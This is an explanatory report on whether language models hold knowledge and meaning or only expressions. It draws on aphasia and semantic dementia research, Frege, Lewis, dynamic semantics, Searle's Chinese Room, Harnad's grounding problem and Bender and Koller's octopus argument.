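# Knowledge, Expression and Meaning in Language Models

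## Knowledge, expressions and what a language model contains

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. These models can write fluently about almost anything, but philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what underlies this ability. One view is that a model has only words. Others are that it has also acquired something that would stay the same if the words were different, much as a person who knows the way to the station can explain it in English or French, or walk there.

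In this report, an *expression* is a word, sentence or other string considered apart from its content. A *stock of expressions* is all the expressions that a speaker or model can take in and produce. *Knowledge* is what a speaker or model has right about something, to the extent that it can stay the same when the wording changes. People disagree about whether knowledge in this sense is something stored or an ability. The *meaning relation* is whatever links expressions to what they express or are about, such as the word "duck" to ducks.

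In people, the stock and the knowledge can occur separately. The best evidence for this comes from neurology, and it is less clear-cut than short summaries suggest.

### Losing sentences and losing things

Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, and global aphasia is its most severe form, affecting both speech and comprehension. Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues (2021) tested two men with global aphasia, S.A. and P.R., in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. Both men had lost most of the language areas of the left hemisphere more than a decade earlier, and neither could name any of sixty pictures aloud.

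For the main test, the researchers used line drawings of one person doing something to another. Half showed an ordinary event, such as a policeman arresting a criminal, and half showed the same pair with the roles swapped. Viewers couldn't judge a drawing from either figure alone, so they had to work out who was doing what to whom. When asked to mark each drawing as plausible or implausible, S.A. got 91.0% right and P.R. 84.6%, compared with an average of 95.7% for healthy people of about the same age. In another test, the same drawings appeared with a sentence of five or six words underneath, and the men had to judge whether the sentence fitted. Healthy people got 98.3% right, while S.A. got 60.8%, a little better than chance, and P.R. got 46.4%, about chance. Both men could usually tell whether the event in a drawing was plausible, but neither could reliably match a drawing to a short sentence.

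Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many similar cases of people with severe language loss who can still do mathematics, reason about causes, follow what another person believes and find their way around. They conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language. They also cite brain scans of healthy people in which the language areas are largely inactive during such tasks, including judgements about objects and events. The claim about objects and events is hard to reconcile with the scans that Ivanova, Fedorenko and colleagues made of healthy adults, whose language areas did respond while they judged the drawings, though less strongly than for sentences. The evidence that this activity is not necessary for the task comes from the two patients.

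A more serious objection is that S.A. and P.R., who had lost grammar and speech, still understood many single words. They matched 60 and 61 of 66 spoken words to the right picture. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment* argues that most of the famous cases of preserved reasoning are patients like these, who may still have inner speech. In the research it reports, people who failed at matching words to pictures and could not produce meaningful language reasoned worse. *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, a review of brain-lesion studies, describes a related result from Baldo and coworkers. Aphasic patients did disproportionately badly on the items that require relational reasoning in Raven's matrices, a wordless test in which one picks the missing piece of a pattern.

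Some of this may come from damage to neighbouring areas, since the language areas lie close to areas that do other work, as Fedorenko and colleagues point out. Outcomes also vary widely. *Different Cognitive Profiles of Patients with Severe Aphasia* describes a study by Van Mourik and colleagues of 17 people with global aphasia, who fell into three groups, from almost intact cognition to severe impairment. A few clear cases are enough to show that knowledge *can* survive the loss of sentences, and S.A., who scored 36 out of 36 on the coloured version of Raven's matrices, is a very clear one. It is much less settled whether knowledge can survive the loss of words as well.

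Adult patients like S.A., who had used English for decades before he fell ill, also don't show that a person could have acquired the knowledge without language. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore turn to deaf children who grow up for years with little or no access to speech or sign. These children can still learn mathematics and build a rich knowledge of the world, but some kinds of reasoning develop late, and lacking language harms them because it is such an important source of information. Watumull rejects the review's whole picture in a rejoinder, *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, and argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them.

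In semantic dementia, a progressive disease in which the temporal lobes waste away, people instead lose their knowledge of what things are while still speaking fluently. *An update on semantic dementia* reports that patients can repeat "violin" or "caterpillar" with no idea what the word means. *Semantic Variant Primary Progressive Aphasia* describes a woman who pointed to the trees outside the hospital and said that she no longer knew what those green things were.

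*A duck with four legs* (Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2003) tested whether these patients had lost only the words by having them draw. Six patients heard the names of 64 animals, fruits, household objects, tools and vehicles, and drew each one. A feature counted as expected if at least six of eight healthy people had drawn it. On average, the patients' drawings contained 53% of the expected features, compared with 95% for the healthy people's. Distinctive features tended to disappear first. Lamps were drawn as boxes, and a duck was drawn with four legs, as if the patient was working from little more than the idea of an animal.

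Drawing from a name still starts with a word, so a second study used pictures instead. Three more patients looked at a picture, counted to fifteen after it was removed, and then drew it. They made significantly more mistakes than when they copied the picture in plain view. All three scored at or above the 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, so a general decline in intelligence does not explain the errors. *Non-verbal semantic impairment in semantic dementia* (Bozeat, Lambon Ralph and colleagues, 2000) reports that ten patients did badly with sounds and pictures as well as with words, and tended to fail on the same items each time. The researchers attributed this to damage to one central network of knowledge used for words, sounds and pictures.

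The patients' fluency is also incomplete. The six patients in the first drawing study could name between none and 61 of the 64 items, so patients lose many nouns along with their knowledge of the things. Grammar, pronunciation and the ability to repeat are spared the longest. Neither disorder therefore removes only knowledge or only language, but the two show opposite patterns of loss, which is hard to explain if knowing about ducks is the same as having sentences about ducks.

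### Three senses of "know"

"Knowledge" covers several things, and the patients do not lose them all together. *Knowing that* is knowledge of a fact, such as that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois. *Knowing how* is being able to do something, such as ride a bicycle. Knowing what a word or sentence means is different from both. *Knowledge of Language*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ernest LePore. Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" and Cinderella starts to run. LePore explains this by saying Cinderella believes that Arabella uttered that sentence, that it means that it is almost midnight, and that Arabella is telling the truth. She concludes from these beliefs that it is almost midnight. She could have understood the sentence but thought Arabella was lying, or she could have learned the time from a clock without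 knowing any English.

Physicists can describe with equations how a cyclist rounds a corner, but the cyclist need not know the equations. Similarly, a speaker's sentences may conform to the rules of English grammar without the speaker knowing those rules, at least in the ordinary sense of being able to think about them or tell someone else. Philosophers who do credit speakers with such knowledge call it *tacit*. A machine's output can also fit a rule or the facts, but this alone does not show that the machine knows them.

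The philosopher Stephen Stich counted the ability to understand some statement of what one knows among the usual marks of ordinary knowledge. The cases of S.A. and P.R. suggest that this cannot be a strict requirement, since both clearly understood who was arresting whom but could not reliably pick out the sentence for it. Semantic dementia separates knowing how from knowing that, though only roughly. *The Role of Conceptual Knowledge in Object Use* (Hodges, Bozeat and colleagues, 2000) starts from reports that some patients go on using objects they can no longer properly explain. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* describes patients who struggle with familiar tools but can still solve mechanical problems. Some practical skill therefore survives, but some seems to have depended on knowing what the tool was for.

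Healthy people routinely separate content from wording. In *Extending Machine Language Models toward Human-Level Language Understanding*, McClelland, Hill and colleagues (2020) describe a classic experiment by Bransford and colleagues in which people remembered the scene they had heard described but not the exact words. Participants heard that two frogs rested on a floating log and that a fish swam under it. They later accepted a version in which the fish swam under *them*, because a fish that passes under the log also passes under the frogs. When the frogs had been *beside* the log, people rejected the same change of pronoun because it described a different event.

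### What is inside a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, which means layers of simple units joined by connections, each with a number attached, its *weight*. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe training as the gradual adjustment of these weights until the network does one task well. The task is next-token prediction. A *token* is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed list, and for any sequence of tokens the model computes how probable each token on the list is as the next one:

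$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \text{token}_2, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

A good model gives "be" a high probability after "To be or not to". The program writes text by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and running the whole computation again.

Everything between the tokens that go in and the probabilities that come out is numbers. The model first replaces each token with a *vector*, a long list of numbers that is at first the same wherever the token occurs. Words that support similar predictions end up with similar vectors. McClelland and colleagues note that this can help a system that has often seen "couch" handle the rarer "settee".

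Then, layer by layer, the model revises each vector in the light of the others, through a mechanism called *attention*. Take "bat" in "John hit the ball with the bat". From the vector for "bat" the model computes a query, compares it with the vector of every word in the context, and gets a similarity score $s_j$ for each word $j$. It turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

$$w_j = \frac{e^{g s_j}}{\sum_k e^{g s_k}}$$

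The larger the constant $g$, the more of the total goes to the best match. The model multiplies each context word's vector by its share and uses the sum of the results to revise the vector for "bat". In McClelland and colleagues' illustration, which uses invented numbers, "hit" gets a large share, and the revised vector suits a baseball bat better than the animal.

All the vectors that a model computes while processing a text make up its *internal activity* for that text. The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model produces new activity for each text.

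A network with only this training is a *base model*. It continues text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Developers turn it into a *chat model* by training it further, first on example prompts with good responses and then on human rankings of its answers.

A model's stock of expressions is at least partly in its weights. The token list holds only parts, and the stock also includes sentences. Any string of tokens can go into a model, but which ones are likely to come out depends on the probabilities, and these depend on the weights. The weights are also the first candidate for the model's knowledge, understood as whatever it has retained from training. The activity is another candidate, since it might contain what the model takes to be true in the text at hand. If knowledge is an ability, we may need to look at what the whole model can do instead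 of at any single part.

S.A.'s language areas are separate tissue from the rest of his brain. Nobody built such a division into a language model, and the same numbers may represent both knowledge of words and knowledge of the world. The closeness of "couch" and "settee" could reflect how people use the two words, or it could be some basic knowledge of what sofas are.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by looking up its replies in a huge table of all possible exchanges. Blockhead is a clear example of a stock of expressions with no knowledge behind it. As Millière and Buckner argue, real language models are different, because they produce text that was not in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Millière and Buckner also warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring from the training task that a model does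 nothing but predict tokens. The warning seems right, but it only removes an argument against knowledge in models and gives no reason to think they have it.

Ivanova and colleagues could use drawings to test their patients without relying on language. A text-only model can't be tested this way because its inputs and outputs are all tokens, so researchers examine its internal activity directly. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect a feature in that activity, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. An *intervention* deliberately changes the activity to see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner cite work by Lasri and colleagues, who erased the information about singular and plural from a model's activity and found that the model got worse at matching verbs to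 their subjects. Brain research offers a similar contrast. Scans of healthy people showed that the language areas were active during the drawing task, but researchers had to test patients with lesions to show that the task could be done without those areas. Even a successful intervention doesn't settle whether an internal state is a representation, because philosophers set further conditions for calling it one.

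Three questions about language models remain open. The first is whether a model contains knowledge as well as expressions, or whether its weights and activity only record, very compactly, which forms go with which. If it does contain knowledge, the second question is how expressions are linked to it. Each sentence might have a fixed content, or each sentence might change what the model takes to be true, which then shapes the sentences it produces next. The third is whether a model with both the knowledge and the link would therefore understand what it reads and writes, or whether understanding requires something more.

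## What a meaning relation is: fixed pairings and updates

Philosophers and linguists debated what links expressions to their content long before language models existed. For about a century, most of those who studied meaning using logic held that to know what a sentence means is to know what would make it true. Groenendijk, Stokhof and Veltman call this view static in *Coreference and Modality*. On this view, the link between words and the world may change over time, but the link does not itself cause change. They defend the dynamic view, on which the meaning of a sentence is the change it makes to what someone takes to be true.

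### Sentences paired with contents

The logician Gottlob Frege started from a puzzle about names. "Hesperus" is an old name for the evening star and "Phosphorus" for the morning star, and both turned out to be the planet Venus. If a name meant only the thing it stands for, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would mean the same as "Hesperus is Hesperus". But the second is trivial, while people needed astronomical observation to discover the first. Frege concluded in 1892 that a name has both a *reference*, the thing it stands for, and a *sense*, the way it presents that thing. A whole sentence also has a sense, which he called a thought, and this is what people believe or deny.

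Frege thought that different people could grasp the same sense. He compared this to people looking at the moon through a telescope. The moon is the reference, the image inside the telescope, which anyone can look at, is the sense, and the image on each viewer's retina is like a private idea. Two people who speak different languages can therefore have the same thought, which makes thoughts, as Frege understood them, a natural candidate for what stays the same when the wording changes. In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) applies the theories of Frege and Bertrand Russell to language models, but grants that other theories may fit how models work better.

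Frege's theory leaves open how a string of sounds gets its sense. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in *Meaning* (1957) that it starts with what speakers intend. A speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on a hearer, such as giving him a belief, and intends this to happen because the hearer recognises that intention. Grice gave the example of showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else, and compared it to drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would convince him even if he came across it by accident. Only the drawing counts as meaning something in Grice's sense, because it gives the man no reason to believe anything unless he realises that the person who drew it is trying to tell him something.

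A speaker can say "It's cold in here" to remark on the temperature or to ask someone to shut the window. David Lewis's *Languages and Language* (1975) explains what stays constant when intentions differ in this way. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Lewis reconciled two pictures of language, as a formal object that maps sentences to propositions and as a rule-governed human activity. A proposition here is a set of *possible worlds*, which are complete ways things could be. A sentence is true if the actual world is in the set that the language assigns to it.

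There are endlessly many such mappings. One of them pairs "The key is in the box" with the worlds in which it is raining. According to Lewis, a mapping L becomes the language of a real population when people follow a convention of being truthful and trusting in L. Truthful speakers utter a sentence only if they believe what it means in L, and trusting hearers believe what they hear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lewis's Theory of Languages as Conventions* gives the conditions for such a convention. Nearly everyone is truthful and trusting in L. Everyone believes that the others are, and this belief gives each person a reason to be so too. People prefer that everyone conforms rather than almost everyone. Some other language would have worked just as well. Everyone knows all this, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is also a convention, since driving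 on the left would work equally well if everybody did it. Lewis was describing an ideal case, and Noam Chomsky and Donald Davidson have rejected the whole conception for different reasons.

The best-known definition of meaning in the debate about language models is close to Grice's. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

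where $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to get across. $M$ is therefore a set of pairs $(e, i)$, each of which joins an expression to an intent that someone can use it to convey. To understand is to get from $e$ to the right $i$. Bender and Koller also recognise a conventional meaning that an expression keeps in every context, which helps the hearer to work out the intent. Intents concern things outside language, such as windows, and this is the premise behind their argument, illustrated by an octopus listening in on an undersea cable, that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

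All of these accounts pair expressions with something, but they disagree about what. None of them requires a word to have the same content everywhere. A static account pairs each expression *in a context* with a content, so it allows the content of "bat" to vary. The fact that a language model revises its vector for "bat" to suit the context is therefore not evidence for the dynamic view.

### Sentences as changes

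The philosopher Robert Stalnaker took a step towards the dynamic view in the 1970s by asking how an assertion changes a conversation. He called the things that people in a conversation take for granted the *common ground*. One can model the common ground as the set of possible worlds in which all of these things are true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics* explains, when the others accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground, which affects how they interpret what comes next. Each accepted assertion rules out some of the worlds that were still open.

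Groenendijk and colleagues consider this only partly dynamic. The conversation changes, but each sentence still contributes an ordinary static proposition, which a single general rule adds to the rest. Veltman's *Defaults in Update Semantics* builds the change into the meaning of the sentence. On his account, knowing what a sentence means is knowing how it changes the information state of anyone who accepts it.

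Let $s$ be an information state, modelled as the set of possibilities that are still open, and let $s[p]$ be the state that results from updating $s$ with the sentence $p$. For a simple sentence $p$, the rules are:

$$s[p] = \{w \in s : p \text{ holds in } w\}$$

$$s[\text{not } p] = s \setminus s[p]$$

$$s[\text{might } p] = \begin{cases} s & \text{if } s[p] \neq \varnothing \\ \varnothing & \text{if } s[p] = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

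Updating on a simple sentence keeps the possibilities in which it holds, and updating on its negation keeps the others. "Might $p$" tests the hearer's state. If updating on $p$ would leave at least one possibility, her state stays as it was. If it would leave none, the result is the empty set, which means that she cannot accept the sentence in her current state.

Suppose that a woman has lost her key and knows only that it is either in the box or in the drawer. Her state is {box, drawer}. Someone tells her, "It might be in the box. It is not in the box." The first sentence passes the test, because the box is still a possibility, and her state stays the same. The second sentence removes the box:

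$$\{\text{box}, \text{drawer}\} \xrightarrow{\text{might be in the box}} \{\text{box}, \text{drawer}\} \xrightarrow{\text{not in the box}} \{\text{drawer}\}$$

Now reverse the order. "It is not in the box" leaves only the drawer, and "It might be in the box" then fails the test:

$$\{\text{box}, \text{drawer}\} \xrightarrow{\text{not in the box}} \{\text{drawer}\} \xrightarrow{\text{might be in the box}} \varnothing$$

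The same two sentences leave one possibility open in one order and none in the other. If meanings were just sets of worlds, and a hearer combined them by keeping only the worlds they share, the order could not matter.

Even the acceptable order is odd if one speaker says both sentences one right after the other. Groenendijk and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which someone says that it might be raining, opens the blinds, and then says that it isn't. They say that a state *supports* a sentence if updating the state with that sentence rules nothing out. Of the two sentences, {box, drawer} supports only "It might be in the box", and {drawer} supports only "It is not in the box". Only the empty state supports both. A speaker can therefore sincerely say one and then the other only if her information changes in between, for example because she looks in the box.

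Veltman calls the rules normative. They specify what a person has to accept, given her state, to respect the conventions for words like "not" and "might", and do not describe what goes on in her head. They also don't cover changes of mind. If the woman has ruled out the box and then sees the key in it, the rules lead to a contradiction, but they don't specify how she should then revise her state.

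Pronouns were an earlier reason for the dynamic view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) gives the example "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help," which means that Mary met a student who needed help. In standard logic, "a student" means only that there is at least one such student, and once that sentence is over, "he" has nothing to refer back to. Hans Kamp and Irene Heim solved this independently in the early 1980s. In Heim's version, a listener keeps a sort of card file on the conversation. "A student" opens a new card, and "he" adds information to an existing one. The cards are representations, and the file as a whole has ordinary truth conditions. Groenendijk and colleagues move this record-keeping into the meaning itself, so that "a student" means, in part, an instruction to open a new entry.

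Suppose that two possibilities are open. In the first, Mary met only Ben, and in the second, she met both Ben and Carl. Both men are students, and in either case only Carl needed help. After the first sentence, the hearer's state has three members, because the new entry might stand for Ben in the first possibility or for either man in the second. "He needed help" removes every member in which the entry stands for Ben. The only member left is the one in which it stands for Carl, which belongs to the second possibility. The hearer has thus learned a fact about the world, that Mary met both men, from the record of what she and the speaker have been talking about.

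### Could fixed contents do the same work?

Veltman concedes that the dynamic approach adds nothing to the static view for a language whose sentences all lack "might". Such a sentence rules out the same worlds whatever the hearer's state. We can therefore define its content as the set of worlds that remain after updating a state of complete ignorance with it. Updating any other state with the sentence keeps only the worlds in that state that also belong to this set.

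"Might" does not fit this pattern. Suppose that "It might be in the box", said of the key, had a fixed content $C$. Then $C$ would have to include the drawer possibility, because the sentence leaves {box, drawer} unchanged, and also exclude it, because the sentence reduces {drawer} to nothing. So the sentence has no fixed content. Veltman's explanation is that a "might" sentence is about the hearer's knowledge of the world, so there is no special set of worlds in which it holds.

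A defender of static contents can answer that the content of "might" depends on the context. On this reading, "It might be in the box" means that, for all we know, the key is in the box. This is true at the start of the conversation but false once "It is not in the box" has joined the common ground, so the hearer then rejects it. Stalnaker's general rule for assertions can therefore cover "might" too. The same strategy can reproduce any update that only removes possibilities. The content of the sentence in state $s$ is whatever the update would leave of $s$, and the general rule adds that content. Pronouns have static treatments too. "He" could be short for a description such as "the student Mary met", an idea that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces back to Quine and Geach in the early 1960s. *Comments on dynamic semantics*, a talk from a 2007 session at which Groenendijk and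 Veltman also spoke, goes further and questions the philosophical basis of dynamic semantics, including what information states are supposed to be. It also disputes the linguistic evidence.

The philosopher Seth Yalcin found a difficulty for the "for all we know" reading in 2007. "Suppose the key is in the box and we don't know that it is" is a good request, but "Suppose the key is in the box and it might not be in the box" is very strange. If "might" reported what the speakers know, the two should sound equally good. The example shows that "might" depends on a body of information, which can be what someone is supposing as well as what anyone knows. It doesn't show that the meaning of a sentence is an update, because Yalcin's own theory explains the example by treating sentences as true or false relative to a world and an information state, without building an update into their meaning. The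 order of the two halves also makes little difference here, since "Suppose it might not be in the box and it is in the box" is just as strange.

Pronouns give the dynamic side a better argument. In a pair of examples that Heim credits to Barbara Partee, I have dropped ten marbles. If I say that I found all of them except one, I can add that it is probably under the sofa. If I say that I found nine of them, the same continuation is much worse, although the two openings are true in exactly the same circumstances. What "it" can refer to must therefore depend on something besides truth conditions. A static theorist can still reply that the wording of the previous sentence is part of the context. The dispute is then largely about whether to record the change in the meanings of words or in general rules about conversation, and the encyclopedia's entry concludes that observation cannot settle whether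 meaning is intrinsically dynamic.

Whether meanings are fixed pairings or updates matters much less for language models than one might expect, because Stalnaker's theory and Veltman's both need an information state that sentences change and that affects what people can say next. A model without such a state would fail on either theory.

### What a dynamic relation requires

So far all the changes have happened within a single conversation, and "key" and "box" have kept the same meanings throughout. Theories of updating usually take this for granted. According to the encyclopedia's entry, they assume a person has the concept of a horse and don't explain what having it involves. But word meanings also change, at two slower speeds. A child who calls every four-legged animal a dog has to narrow the word's meaning, which may take months. A community's usage can also drift over centuries. For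 example, "deer" once meant any animal. In Lewis's terms, English speakers have moved from one mapping to another, which they could do because their convention was arbitrary. A static account can describe this kind of drift as one pairing replacing another, without any sentence having a change as its meaning.

One conversation can sometimes change a little of what someone takes words to stand for. In *Assertion Revisited*, Stalnaker returns to Frege's example and imagines a man called O'Leary who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus. According to the usual theory of names, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in every possible world, so it should rule nothing out, yet O'Leary learns something from it. Stalnaker considers worlds where two different heavenly bodies appear in the places Venus actually appears, one in the evening and one in the morning, and people call the first "Hesperus" and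 the second "Phosphorus". If O'Leary can't rule out such worlds, he is unsure both what the names stand for and what is in the sky, and one sentence can correct him on both.

These speeds correspond roughly to different parts of a language model. During a conversation, only the text and the model's internal activity change. Training changes the weights and is closer to a child's learning. If the community's usage shifts, the weights can reflect the change only if developers train the model on newer text, though a user can explain the new usage in a conversation.

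The discussion above implies four conditions for a dynamic relation between expressions and knowledge. The list is this report's own summary.

1. There is a state distinct from the sentence. A transcript of a conversation grows with every sentence, but it contains only more expressions. The woman could reach the state {drawer} by hearing "It is not in the box", by hearing the same news in French, or by looking in the box.
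2. The sentence changes this state in the way its meaning requires. Someone who gets anxious at any mention of keys also changes state when she hears the sentence, but in a way that has nothing to do with what it means. Two sentences with the same meaning should rule out the same possibilities, and a "might" sentence that passes its test should rule out none.
3. Later expressions depend on the changed state. If the woman now says "I'll try the drawer", she should say it because she has ruled out the box.
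4. The pairing of words with content can itself be revised. Veltman's formal system satisfies the other three conditions but not this one, because what its simple sentences are about never changes.

The conditions are compatible with both Stalnaker's view and Veltman's, since "the way its meaning requires" could involve either a fixed content plus a general rule or an update built into the words. They also don't specify where the information state is. According to the encyclopedia's entry, it could extend beyond a person's head to include part of her surroundings.

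This makes the first condition hard to check in a language model, because the model can use the whole conversation each time it produces a token. If it reads that the key is not in the box and later writes that the key is in the drawer, it may have ruled out a possibility and relied on the result, or it may have produced the later words directly from the earlier ones. The conversation is the same in both cases, so researchers need an intervention that leaves the text unchanged to tell them apart.

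## The view that language models have expressions only

When a model follows "The key is not in the box" with "It is in the drawer", the simplest explanation is that one string of words led directly to the other, and nothing in between had to do with a key. On this view, models write well but know nothing about keys, boxes or anything else outside the text. The best-known argument for this view is older than language models and applies to every computer program.

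### A man following rules

The philosopher John Searle was responding to programs by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether he ate the hamburger, such a program can answer no, even though the story doesn't say, because its programmers gave it a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers claimed that a program like this literally understands the story.

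In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) imagined doing a computer program's job himself. He sits in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing, which to him is only squiggles. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its shapes to the first, and a third, with rules for which shapes to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and call the shapes he hands back answers. He becomes so good at this that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer running the program would do, so Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

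The first reply Searle discusses is the systems reply, which holds that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* puts it, the story makes us "focus on the wrong agent". Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises everything and works outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese, so the system can't understand it either.

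This doesn't follow, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. For example, a man's heart may weigh 300 grams even though the man doesn't. The computer scientist John McCarthy made a similar objection in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980). He called the man Mr. Hyde and the process running in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Mr. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Dr. Jekyll might, if he meets the other conditions for understanding.

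Searle also found it absurd that a person who doesn't understand Chinese could understand it in conjunction with "bits of paper". Critics in The New York Review of Books took this remark as a sign that he had misunderstood the reply. The image of a person with bits of paper is misleading about scale. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of weights, so a man doing its arithmetic by hand, at one multiplication a second, would need thousands of years to produce a single token. Our sense of what a man with a rule book could understand may not be a reliable guide to a system this large.

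Searle has a better answer, which doesn't depend on parts and wholes. He says that the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese part knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". His opponents dispute this, and can reply that rules good enough to answer any question about hamburgers would have to contain a lot of information about hamburgers. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats the room as setting the task of explaining how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols doesn't, not as proving that the task is impossible.

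Even in Searle's account, the room contains more than expressions. The script in the first batch serves as Schank's description of restaurants, so the room holds some information about restaurants, at least for anyone who can read the script. But the room seems to lack a connection between those symbols and actual restaurants.

### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad treated this missing connection as a problem in its own right. As Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), he asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning independently of how people interpret them. He compared the machine to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more Chinese words, and, as *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) describes it, the learner eventually returns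 to words already looked up without having learned what any of them means. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) quotes Harnad, who called the meanings we read into a machine "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

People escape the circle because they learn some words without definitions. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports that his students struggle to explain what "red" means but easily recognise red things. Once a person knows some words in this way, they can learn others from definitions. In Harnad's example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, points out that the regress ends once enough of the defining words are linked to the world. A learner therefore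 needs only a starting set of such words, which a model that has learned from text alone doesn't seem to have.

Harnad thought the problem was solvable. Mollo and Millière note that he was writing about older AI programs, which worked by manipulating symbols, and that his solution was to combine such programs with neural networks. Searle's argument also covers neural networks. Harnad's argument therefore needs an extra step before it applies to language models, and the comparison with a dictionary may no longer hold once that step is added. The text used in training includes weather reports, recipes and court records as well as definitions. Its writers were often looking at the things they described, so which words occur together depends partly on what the world is like. We can't tell from the dictionary example whether a learner could make use of this dependence.

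Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn ...", so more text or a more capable system would not help. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day, it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

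A suspects nothing at first, because small talk follows patterns that the octopus has seen many times. Bender and Koller then consider two harder messages, also discussed in *To Dissect an Octopus*, a guide to the debate about their paper. In the first, A sends B instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks B to build one and report back. The octopus can't follow the instructions, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but it can still reply that this is a great idea. A may be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning of the reply herself. In the second, a bear attacks A, and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, which are all she has. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here, because a useful answer would require it to connect words with things, and it has no similar exchange to copy.

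Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between expressions and intents, and the octopus observes only the expressions. The conclusion that it can't learn the link also requires assuming that the expressions give it no usable evidence about the intents. That assumption isn't true in general, since people often work out what they can't observe from its effects on what they can. For example, codebreakers have deciphered unknown scripts. Harnad argued that they succeed because they already know another language and the world that people write about. This shows that prior knowledge helps, but not that a learner with vastly more text would still need it.

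Chatbots can now do much of what the octopus supposedly could not. They usually give sensible advice on how to face a bear with only a couple of sticks, and they can suggest improvements to a catapult from a description. Millière and Buckner report that models reliably pass short controlled Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail an informal version of this test.

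These successes undermine the idea that a system without meaning will get caught, but they don't refute the claim that form alone can't teach meaning. Many current chatbots have also learned from images, so the claim doesn't cover them. A model may also be adapting written advice about bears, which is plentiful, without connecting any of its words to bears. Still, either a system that has learned mostly from text can connect words with things, or it can give useful answers in an emergency without doing so. Defenders of the octopus argument can choose the second option, but this brings them back to Searle's position that a machine can converse perfectly and understand nothing. They then can't use a chatbot's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't understand, because on this position how well it talks doesn't show whether it understands.

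### From the training task to the trained system

A shorter argument is that training rewards a base model only for predicting tokens, and tokens are forms, so the trained model must deal only in forms. The unstated premise is that training on a task can put into a system only what the task is about.

Millière and Buckner call reliance on this premise the "redescription fallacy" and give two reasons why it is a mistake. Chat models go through further training for other goals, such as being helpful and honest. More importantly, the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. Natural selection, for example, favours only whatever leaves more offspring, yet it has produced eyes.

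Suppose someone trains a network to predict the next entry in centuries of tide tables that never mention the moon. Because tides depend on the moon, a network that predicts the entries well might contain a quantity that rises and falls with the moon's phases, or it might use a cruder method. We would have to examine the trained network to find out, and Millière and Buckner draw the same conclusion about language models.

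On a more careful version of the argument, a state inside the network may vary with the moon but does not have the function of doing so. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Patrick Butlin for the worry that predicting tokens gives internal states the function of tracking only text. Mollo and Millière reply that later training on human preferences can give some states the function of carrying information about the world. If this is right, a chat model could have representations of the world that its base model lacked, even if the two contained much the same information.

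Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, says that systems such as GPT-3 exploit statistics about which words and phrases occur together. This results in "meaning-semblant" behaviour, which resembles what a person might produce. As Millière and Buckner summarise her argument, sensitivity to these statistics explains the behaviour better than sensitivity to meaning does.

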